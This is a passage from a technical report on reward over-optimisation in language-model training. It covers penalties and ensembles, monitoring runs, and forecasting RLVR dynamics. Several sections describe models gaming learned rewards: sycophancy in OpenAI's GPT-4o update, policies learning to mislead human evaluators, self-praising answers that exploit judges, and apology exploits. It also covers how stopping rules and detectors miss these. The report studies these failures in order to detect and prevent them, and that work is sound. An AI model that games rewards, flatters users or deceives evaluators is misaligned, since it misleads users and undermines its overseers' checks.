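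Some methods update the reward model without collecting new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. For each prompt, they treat the response with the highest current score as preferred to the one with the lowest. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

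These improvements are substantial and take little extra computation, but they are not evidence about fresh human labels. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response, the next update treats that response as the preferred one. In the summarisation task, retraining only the scoring head on such labels, without the activations, reduced the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. The win rates also compare finished policies, so they do not show whether the gold peak moved.

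### Chi-squared penalties

A different approach is to make it more expensive for the policy to favour responses that the base model rarely gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this and propose the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(policy, base) = average over the base model's responses of (policy(y)/base(y) − 1)²

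If the objective is the expected proxy reward minus (λ/2) × χ², its solution is

policy(y) = base(y) × [1 + (proxy(y) − mean proxy)/λ]

The mean is over the base model's responses, and the formula holds as long as no bracketed term is negative. The probability of a response now grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. The difference is large in the example with four responses, where D is rare and bad but has the highest proxy reward. The table compares the two penalties at the same mean proxy reward.

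| Penalty | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 0.765 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 7.2% |
| Chi-squared, λ = 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.8% |

With the KL penalty, the policy has a mean gold reward of 0.35, the same as the base model. The policy does much better with the chi-squared penalty, even though its KL divergence from the base model is larger.

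By the linear formula, the gain in gold reward is the covariance of the proxy and gold rewards under the base model, divided by λ, which is 0.205/0.5 = 0.41 in the example. Gold reward therefore rises whenever the two rewards are positively correlated among the base model's responses. That increase is no longer guaranteed once λ is small enough that some bracket would be negative, which happens below 0.45 in the example. At λ = 0.01, D has a probability of 26% and the mean gold reward is −0.40, so the penalty delays the failure but does not rule it out.

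Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that covers any policy. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the base model, and measure both gains in base-model standard deviations. If ρ is positive, then

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

This follows from splitting the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its mean can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Any further rise in the proxy must come from the gold reward. In the example, ρ is 0.77, so the chi-squared policy's gold reward must rise by at least 0.25 in the original units.

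Such guarantees apply only close to the base model. The χ² divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so it exceeds 22,000 when KL is 10 nats. At that point, with ρ = 0.77, the proxy would have to rise by about 95 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain. A strict χ² limit would therefore rule out many policies that are useful in practice. The χ² divergence is also hard to measure from samples, because a few responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

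Huang, Zhan and colleagues avoid measuring it by changing one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward is λ log(policy/base), and their method, χPO, replaces it with

λ × [log(policy/base) + policy/base]

which corresponds to a penalty that combines KL and chi-squared divergence. Making a response ten times as likely adds 2.3λ to DPO's implicit reward and 11.3λ to that of χPO. The new method can therefore fit the same preference with a much smaller change in probabilities.

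The amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy provably depends on how well the base model covers that policy's responses. For standard methods, it typically depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Combining DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on good responses does not generally give the same protection. The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and provably no method can provide the same guarantee without that assumption.

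### Pessimism and limits on n

Chi-squared penalties are one form of pessimism, which means scoring responses lower when their quality is uncertain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much pessimism can achieve when the proxy is already fixed. The paper measures coverage, C, as the average of policy(y)/base(y) over responses y drawn from the policy, which equals 1 + χ². A policy that answers only with the best 1% of the base model's responses has C = 100.

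Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on base-model responses. For any selection method and any attainable C of at least 16, they prove that there is a case in which the method falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least

√C × ε/4

For C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. Extra computation cannot remove it, because it comes from missing information about the gold reward.

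Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that it can get worse as n grows past a threshold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many responses and accepts or rejects them so that the output approximates the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. They prove that this method reaches the best possible guarantee up to constant factors, and that a larger n does not make it worse.

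On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. With the pessimistic method, the proxy reward levelled off and accuracy did not fall. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty and generate many samples for each prompt.

A developer who prefers ordinary best-of-n can derive a cautious limit on n from ε. The coverage of best-of-n is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's scores for the selected responses are therefore too high by at most about ε√(n/2) on average. With ε = 0.1, an n of about 50 or less keeps this bound below 0.5.

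The rule depends on an accurate estimate of ε. In the earlier example of a bug that adds 100 to one response in 1,000, the true ε is 3.2, but a test of 100 responses would probably not include the bug, giving an estimate of zero. For a well-tested proxy, the limit can be far too strict, because it assumes that selection favours the proxy's errors as much as possible. The compute needed for sampling may also set the limit. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

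### Capped and reshaped rewards

Developers can also change the scores before optimising them. The simplest change is a cap, which reduces any score above a limit to that limit. In the four-response example, a cap of 1.5 reduces D's proxy reward from 4 to 1.5, the same as C's. At λ = 0.5, the probability of D falls from 38% to 0.4%, and the mean gold reward rises from −0.74 to 0.65.

A cap also discards real differences in quality. If D were an excellent response with a gold reward of +3, the capped policy would have a mean gold reward of 0.68, compared with 1.56 without the cap. A developer can reasonably set the cap at the highest score where they have checked that proxy and gold reward still agree.

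A smoother alternative uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score into the predicted probability of beating a fixed reference response. The first point above the reference score then adds about as much reward as the next three combined, so the policy gains less from extreme scores. Any bounded reward also removes the heavy tails that can make a KL penalty ineffective.

Reshaping cannot correct the proxy's ranking. If the proxy scores a bad answer above a good one and both scores are below the cap, optimisation still favours the bad answer. Subtracting a penalty for a known fault, such as excessive length, can change the ranking, but it corrects only for that fault. For example, the length correction that Rafailov and colleagues added to DPO did not eliminate the decline in quality.

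### Which restraint suits which failure

The restraints address different failures, so a developer can combine them. The combination with the most direct evidence in this report is a small KL penalty with a conservative ensemble, which Coste and colleagues tested in PPO runs.

| Restraint | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or KL penalty | Training continues past the gold peak | A low peak; harmful changes at a small KL |
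| Mean of an ensemble | Reward models make independent random errors | Errors that all members share |
| Minimum of an ensemble, or mean minus variance | One or a few reward models greatly overrate a response | Errors that all members share |
| Fresh labels | The reward model is wrong about responses that the base model rarely gives | Labellers' own mistakes; policies that have already over-optimised |
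| Chi-squared penalty or pessimistic sampling | Optimisation greatly multiplies the probability of rare, overrated responses | Errors on common responses; improvements that require a large change |
| Limit on n | Best-of-n finds rare, overrated responses | Errors on common responses |
| Capped or reshaped reward | A few extreme scores dominate optimisation | Wrong rankings below the cap; real improvements above it |

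## How to notice over-optimisation during a run

Early stopping and divergence budgets depend on knowing when true quality stops improving. Proxy reward and KL divergence can't show this, even together. In the four-response example, both were the same whether D was a bad response or an excellent one. A developer also needs an estimate of gold reward that isn't used in training.

### What to log, and how often

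The numbers in this procedure are starting points.

1. Before training, set aside several hundred prompts and choose the independent measure, such as human judges or a language model from a different family than the reward model. Score two separate samples of base-model responses to learn how much each signal varies by chance.
2. Every few training steps, log the proxy reward, the KL from the base model, the mean response length, the entropy and the most common phrases. The responses generated for training supply all of these at little extra cost. If the reward combines several signals, log each one separately, since one of them may account for the whole increase.
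3. At about ten checkpoints up to the divergence budget, apply the independent measure to new responses to the reserved prompts. Space the checkpoints evenly in d, for example at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats, because the fitted gold curves depend on d.
4. At the same checkpoints, have someone read 20 random responses and the 20 with the highest proxy reward.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
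| Proxy and independent measure both rise | Real improvement | Continue |
| Proxy rises, independent measure stays level | The gains are specific to the proxy, or the sample is too small | Pause and compare with the best earlier checkpoint on more prompts |
| Proxy rises, independent measure falls by more than its sampling error | Over-optimisation | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| One phrase or format spreads quickly | The reward model may overrate it | Pause and score pairs of responses that differ only in that feature |
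| Proxy and independent measure both fall | Unstable training or a bug | Stop and investigate |
| KL passes the budget | The forecast no longer applies | Stop until new gold scores are available |

Infrequent evaluation can make a stopping rule useless. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that stops a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score. The rule saved 24% of the planned compute with an evaluation after every 5% of the run, 10% with one after every 15%, and less than 1% with one after every 30%. Quality in the simulated runs peaked 55% to 75% of the way through, so when evaluations were far apart, a run often ended before the second fall.

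### An invented run

The numbers in this table are invented. The independent measure is the share of 300 prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to the base model's. The last column is the share of responses that end with the same offer of further help.

| Step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Win rate | Length (tokens) | Entropy per token (nats) | Same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
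| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 210 | 1.10 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 58% | 225 | 1.09 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 64% | 240 | 1.08 | 4% |
| 1,500 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 67% | 262 | 1.07 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 66% | 310 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 2,500 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 62% | 385 | 1.02 | 34% |
| 3,000 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 55% | 470 | 0.98 | 61% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the win rate peaks at step 1,500. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4. The 1-point fall from the peak by step 2,000 could therefore easily be noise. The 5-point fall by step 2,500 is 1.3 standard errors, which is still inconclusive. Only the 12-point fall by step 3,000, at 3 standard errors, is clear evidence of a decline.

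A rule of stopping after two consecutive falls would end this run at step 2,500, and the developer would return to the checkpoint from step 1,500. The extra 1,000 steps waste computation but don't make the final model worse, as long as the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints. The measurements are too noisy to show which of steps 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 is best, so if rare failures matter more than a point or two of win rate, the checkpoint with the smallest KL of the three is a reasonable choice. The 67% win rate is probably too high, because it is the largest of several noisy measurements. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would give an unbiased figure.

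Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer prompts than comparing their win rates against the base model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a checkpoint with a 67% win rate against the base model should beat one with a 62% win rate about 55% of the time. Detecting that advantage at 3 standard errors takes about 750 prompts, compared with about 1,650 to detect the difference between the two win rates.

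The repeated ending gives an earlier warning. The share of responses with this ending rose from 6% to 15% between steps 1,500 and 2,000, an increase of 3.6 standard errors. The increase doesn't show whether the responses became worse, but comparing the judge's verdicts on responses with and without the ending would help to answer that.

KL gives little sign of this change, because raising a feature's share from 3% to 15% requires only 0.13 of the 8.8 nats at step 2,000.

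### Length, entropy and internal signals

Length is usually the first of these signals to check. Lambert describes it as the surface feature that preference data reward most and the easiest to over-optimise. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model with several algorithms, one of which, REINFORCE++, made answers 47% longer. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark rose by 10.6 percentage points, but by only 5.9 after correcting for length. Its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

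Longer answers can be better, so growth in length is a reason to check quality but not evidence that it has declined. Huang and colleagues combined their method, which updates the reward model during training, with another algorithm, RLOO. The combination made answers 31% longer than the base model's and raised both benchmark scores.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. It is the average of −log policy(y) over the policy's own responses, and it forms one part of the KL:

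KL(policy, base) = average of −log base(y) − entropy

This average is also over the policy's responses, so it measures how improbable they are under the base model. KL can grow because the policy concentrates on fewer responses, which lowers the entropy, or because it moves to responses the base model rarely gives, which raises the first term. The second change is more worrying because the reward model has learned from few such responses.

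A check for falling entropy alone would not have detected the collapse in the four-response example at λ = 0.5. Entropy rose from 0.90 to 1.27 nats, and the first term rose from 0.90 to 3.62.

Counting phrases in the policy's responses can expose a specific fault in the reward model. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy exploited this persistently, and the run collapsed. One can test for such a fault directly by adding an apology to ordinary base-model answers and checking whether their proxy reward rises.

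Over-optimised responses also produce different hidden states in the policy from normal ones. Huang and colleagues compared groups of eight over-optimised and eight normal responses. The average similarity of their hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among over-optimised ones, but only 0.45 between the two kinds, so the two kinds form fairly distinct clusters. However, the researchers knew in advance which responses were over-optimised, which a developer wouldn't know during a run. Part of the difference may also come from shared wording, which is easier to detect by counting phrases.

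In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose an alarm based on the reward model's internal representations. They train the reward model to discard information unrelated to preferences, then measure how far each of the policy's responses lies from the base model's responses in these representations, relative to how spread out the base model's responses are. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of base-model responses should lie that far away. The alarm tracks the share of outliers, which should start near 1% if the representations are roughly normally distributed.

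Miao and colleagues report that over-optimised responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled the over-optimised responses, so the result depends on the accuracy of those labels. They also propose penalising the same distance during training. A developer who does that needs another way to detect over-optimisation, because training then reduces the share of outliers whether or not quality improves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that any metric used as a penalty or a stopping signal is subject to the same problem.

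### False alarms, misses and lead time

Zhang and colleagues compared stopping rules by their false-alarm rates. They simulated a computing cluster on which 80% of the jobs optimised a learned reward, and 60% of those jobs over-optimised. The rules had no access to the labels.

| Stopping rule | Over-optimising runs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped | Share of stops that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
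| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Plateau in training loss | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Fixed point, halfway or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

The fixed rule stops every reward-optimisation run, including the healthy ones, so its false-alarm rate can be below 100% only because the healthy jobs include other kinds of training. When the loss rule stopped a run, it was right no more often than a rule that stops every run. Training loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy and over-optimising runs, so a plateau did not help to tell them apart.

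The evaluation rule works less well when evaluation scores are noisy. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89% of over-optimising runs and stopped 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% of over-optimising runs and stopped 14% of healthy ones.

The simulated runs were also easier to classify than real ones are likely to be. Quality in the over-optimising runs fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak, and in the healthy runs it rose until the end. A run whose quality plateaus is harder to classify. If quality is constant and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores will be in descending order one time in six. Over ten checkpoints, the chance that this happens at least once is 77%. Two consecutive falls are therefore a good reason to pause and take a larger sample, but not enough to diagnose over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues say the main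 test still missing is to replay the rule on real training records.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm in a related setting, in which fine-tuning on examples makes a model broadly misaligned. Five checkpoints (2.0%) were false positives, all from runs that later crossed the danger threshold. But in the 24 runs that both triggered the alarm and crossed the threshold, the alarm came before the crossing in four, at the same step in 16 and after it in four.

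A policy's behaviour can change before its reward does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, in one set of runs with an agent that acts over several turns, the number of turns per episode jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell. It suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning. However, a falling reward is a different failure from over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising.

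To measure how accurately a detector dates the problem, researchers need runs in which they know when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* creates such runs by adding a bonus for a known feature, such as self-praise, to a judge's score. The researchers date the onset to the point where both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus has grown and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring responses. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

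Several detectors then had to find the onset from the training records, without access to the separate scores. The best was a language-model agent that compared early and late checkpoints and ran its own calculations. It found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A monitor that judged sampled checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six, whether or not it could see the proxy reward. Reading responses next to earlier ones is therefore more useful than reading them in isolation. All six runs contained the fault, so the comparison measures misses and timing but not false alarms.

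The same experiments suggest that the features to watch first are those whose early correlation with success is not especially low. The researchers measured how strongly each feature correlated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. The two features with the lowest correlations took more than 450 steps to take hold, while the three with little or no such disadvantage took hold within 116 steps.

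Some detectors use the training gradients instead of the text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports reliable detection from the earliest checkpoints of a mathematics run, before exploitation became dominant at step 20. Two other detectors reached F1 scores of at most 53% and 43% in those early steps. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, where 100% is best.

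### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

Most checks on OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o looked good before its release. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Many of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but it suspects that the combination caused the sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the memory feature made the sycophancy worse.

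The offline evaluations that had looked good covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In the small user trial, OpenAI tracked ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. The ratings were of the same kind that the new signal rewarded, so the trial was not a fully independent measure.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the expert testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The testers had the impression that something was slightly off, but the numbers were positive, and OpenAI chose to launch the update.

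The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. In the second, published on 2 May, it described the review process in more detail and said the decision to launch was wrong.

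After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative signals of these problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

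Lambert's explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest. Logging each reward signal separately would show whether user ratings were rising much faster than the rest, but not that flattery was the cause, so the testers' vague complaint deserved a specific follow-up test.

### When the evaluators are fooled

An independent measure that relies on human judgement can also fail if the optimised policy misleads the evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made models more convincing to human evaluators but not more correct.

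A gold curve that measures evaluators' approval can rise even if the model gives no more correct answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 70% although still half of the answers are wrong.

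Developers can correct for this if they include some questions with known answers. The share of correct answers is

(approval rate − approval of wrong answers) / (approval of correct answers − approval of wrong answers)

With the new figures, this gives (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.6), or 50%. Using the old approval rate for wrong answers would give 75%, so the developer has to remeasure that rate on each checkpoint's own wrong answers.

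Language-model judges can fail in a similar way. In the experiments with deliberately biased judges, one policy learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the bias scored 33.3%. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have kept the self-praising policy. The researchers suggest that the exploited style happened to match the Arena-Hard judge's preferences.

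Large numbers of human votes don't remove the problem. Lambert describes how, when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of the Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released behaved differently and later ranked far lower. The votes were a poor guide to the released model, although the difference in ranking doesn't prove that the voters were wrong about what they liked.

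Measures with different weaknesses are therefore more useful than additional measures of the same kind. For example, Olmo 3's developers chose a checkpoint of their open model with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did better on chat benchmarks judged by language models. Choosing among many checkpoints can also over-optimise the measures used to compare them, so a developer should keep one measure out of the choice and use it only on the checkpoint finally selected.

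## Whether training on verifiable rewards is more predictable

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. The check isn't trained on comparisons, so it has no learned scores to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses. It usually gives 0 or 1, which rules out the extreme scores behind heavy-tailed errors. Since 2025, several groups have reported that training on verifiable rewards moves a model's weights along a nearly straight path, and that early data can predict later pass rates.

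### What a fixed check gets wrong

Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. A final answer can be right by luck or after faulty reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight guesses is rewarded is 90%. Checks can also reject correct answers, such as a fraction when the answer key has a decimal.

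Under the exact solution of the penalised objective, wrong answers that pass the check do less damage than a reward model's errors. All passing responses have the same reward, so optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the base model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes the check 1% of the time, correct answers will still be 20 times as common as wrong answers that pass after optimisation.

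| | Base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 63% | 93% | 95% |
| Wrong but passes | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Fails | 79% | 34% | 2% | 0% |

The share of correct answers rises throughout, and the ratio of false passes to correct answers stays at 1 to 20. A rare response with a top score cannot come to dominate the way D did in the four-response example.

However, the ratio of false passes to correct answers comes from the base model, and it can be much higher on hard problems. If 1 in 1,000 of the base model's attempts is correct and 1 in 100 is wrong but passes, then 91% of the optimised policy's answers are wrong but pass. A wrong answer that passes can also do more harm than an obvious failure, so a rise in correct answers doesn't guarantee better quality overall.

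### Why many recipes drop the KL penalty

With a learned reward, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. As the policy moves away from those responses, a fixed check doesn't lose accuracy in the same way, so this reason for the penalty is weaker. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also argued that training a model to reason at length is supposed to take it far from its starting point. Their 2025 method DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, omits the penalty entirely.

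Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also start from a version of GRPO without a KL term, and note that this is consistent with reports on large training runs. Other recipes keep a very weak penalty. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used a coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, 100 nats of KL divergence reduces the reward by only 0.1.

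In theory, even a weak penalty (any λ > 0) makes the optimum unique, and at that optimum false passes make up the same share of all passes as under the base model. With no penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that passes only by exploiting weak tests. The path of training determines which of these policies a run approaches.

A developer who drops the penalty still has to log KL to compare the run with a divergence budget.

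### One dominant direction in the weights

Cai and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's values from the trained model's. They then used singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a size. They kept only the largest component, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the base model.

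Across several algorithms and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this "rank-1" model averaged 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. The paper's abstract reports this as over 99% of the gain, but the ratio includes the base model's own accuracy. For example, if the base model scores 40% and the trained model 53%, then 99.17% of the trained model's accuracy is 52.6%. That is a gain of 12.6 points out of 13, or 97%.

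The result holds for only some kinds of training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest component alone gave 100% of the final accuracy after DAPO, 62% after DPO and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The total weight change was also far smaller under DAPO, with an average norm of 0.01, compared with 0.79 under DPO and 10.75 under supervised fine-tuning.

Cai and colleagues next asked whether the dominant direction changes linearly. They fitted each checkpoint's accuracy as a linear function of that direction and reported an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The fit relates the direction to accuracy, not to training time. It is also weak evidence by itself, because each direction has thousands of dimensions, and with far fewer checkpoints than dimensions, this kind of regression would give a high R² even for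 random vectors.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) tests more directly whether the weights move linearly over training. It finds one main direction for the whole training path and measures how far the weights have moved along it at each step. A linear fit of this distance against training step had an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices.

### Straight lines in single weights and outputs

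Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight against the training step. They studied twelve runs with verifiable rewards, using three algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every run. A weight that drifted at random would give an average R² of about 0.44, close to the 0.43 they found for supervised fine-tuning.

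They also measured the model's outputs. They had the base model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, then recorded the probabilities that every later checkpoint assigned to the tokens in those solutions. The log-probabilities changed almost as regularly as the weights, with median R² values of 0.73 to 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while the probabilities of many tokens in calculations barely changed.

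Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to noise in the reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it can reinforce wrong steps and penalise correct ones. Over many updates these errors largely cancel, leaving a steady push towards patterns common in successful solutions. The researchers prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the successful responses at the start, if the model stays close enough to its starting point.

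In an experiment that supports this explanation, adding random sign changes to the loss in supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. The linearity also persisted with a different optimiser and with larger learning rates, so neither the usual optimiser nor small steps can be the main cause.

If the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, the distance from the base model would be easy to forecast early in a run. This could also explain why KL grew quadratically in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether training on learned rewards also moves the weights in straight lines.

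### How far extrapolation holds

A practical test is to predict a later model from early checkpoints. Cai and colleagues' method, AlphaRL, fits the relation between the dominant direction and accuracy on MATH-500, then solves for the weight change that should give the final accuracy. They tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because some of the paper's averages don't match those scores.

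| Algorithm | After 10% of training | Extrapolated from 10% | After 40% of training | Extrapolated from 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.5 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 |

The claimed 2.5-times speed-up comes from stopping training at 40% and extrapolating the rest. Extrapolating from that point produced 99% of the remaining improvement for DAPO, but only 59% for GRPO and 44% for RLOO. Extrapolating from 10% of training produced between 30% and 46%. AlphaRL also worked in a simple poker game, where a policy's win rate was 43% after 40% of training, 59% after extrapolation from that point, and 65% after full training.

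The target accuracy may be hard to set in practice, because Cai and colleagues measure accuracy relative to the fully trained model. If the fit uses that measure, a developer has to know or guess how well the finished run will perform before making the prediction.

Wang and colleagues extrapolate weights directly from two checkpoints. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems, peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900, then fell because small errors in the estimated slope grow with distance. The best distance depends on the task, and they recommend finding it on validation data. The straight line therefore predicts where the weights will go, but not when quality will stop improving.

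Alternating between real training and extrapolation worked better. With 20 real steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, a model needed 180 real steps to pass 38% on AIME 2024, compared with 1,100 under ordinary training, which is the speed-up of 6.1 times that the paper reports. With the best schedule, reaching 40% took 900 real steps, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted straight lines to the dominant component of each weight matrix's update at the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the matrices, R² was below zero, so the average of the later values would have been a better prediction.

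This is compatible with the earlier results. A line can fit a whole run well and still miss the next short stretch, where the weights change so little that a small error in slope matters. Forecasting requires predicting checkpoints outside the fitted range, so the high R² values for complete runs overstate how useful the lines are.

Chen and colleagues also compared AlphaRL with full-parameter GRPO after 250 steps. AlphaRL was less accurate on three of four models, including the two largest, where it scored 21.6% to GRPO's 23.1% on one and 25.0% to 26.3% on the other. Their own method trains a small network to predict curved paths. After 150 real steps, a prediction and 100 more real steps, it slightly outperformed 400 steps of ordinary training on all four models. Because they were promoting a rival to AlphaRL, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

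Wang and colleagues observed that weights also stop following straight lines late in training, near entropy collapse, when the policy concentrates on very few continuations. They don't know which happens first. If linearity breaks down first, the change could serve as an early warning of collapse.

### Forecasting the pass rate from compute

Khatri and colleagues forecast performance without looking at the weights. They fitted this curve to the pass rate, R, as a function of training compute, C:

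R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. For example, with invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 2 and M = 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 40% at 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% at 4,000, 58% at 8,000 and 59% at 16,000.

The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early data made the fits unstable. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage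 points on the ceiling.

This is much stronger evidence than a fit made after the fact, and it covers a far longer range than most tests of Gao and colleagues' laws. But it holds for a fixed model, dataset and recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% for one recipe. Longer responses and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a recipe that leads at low compute can fall behind at higher compute.

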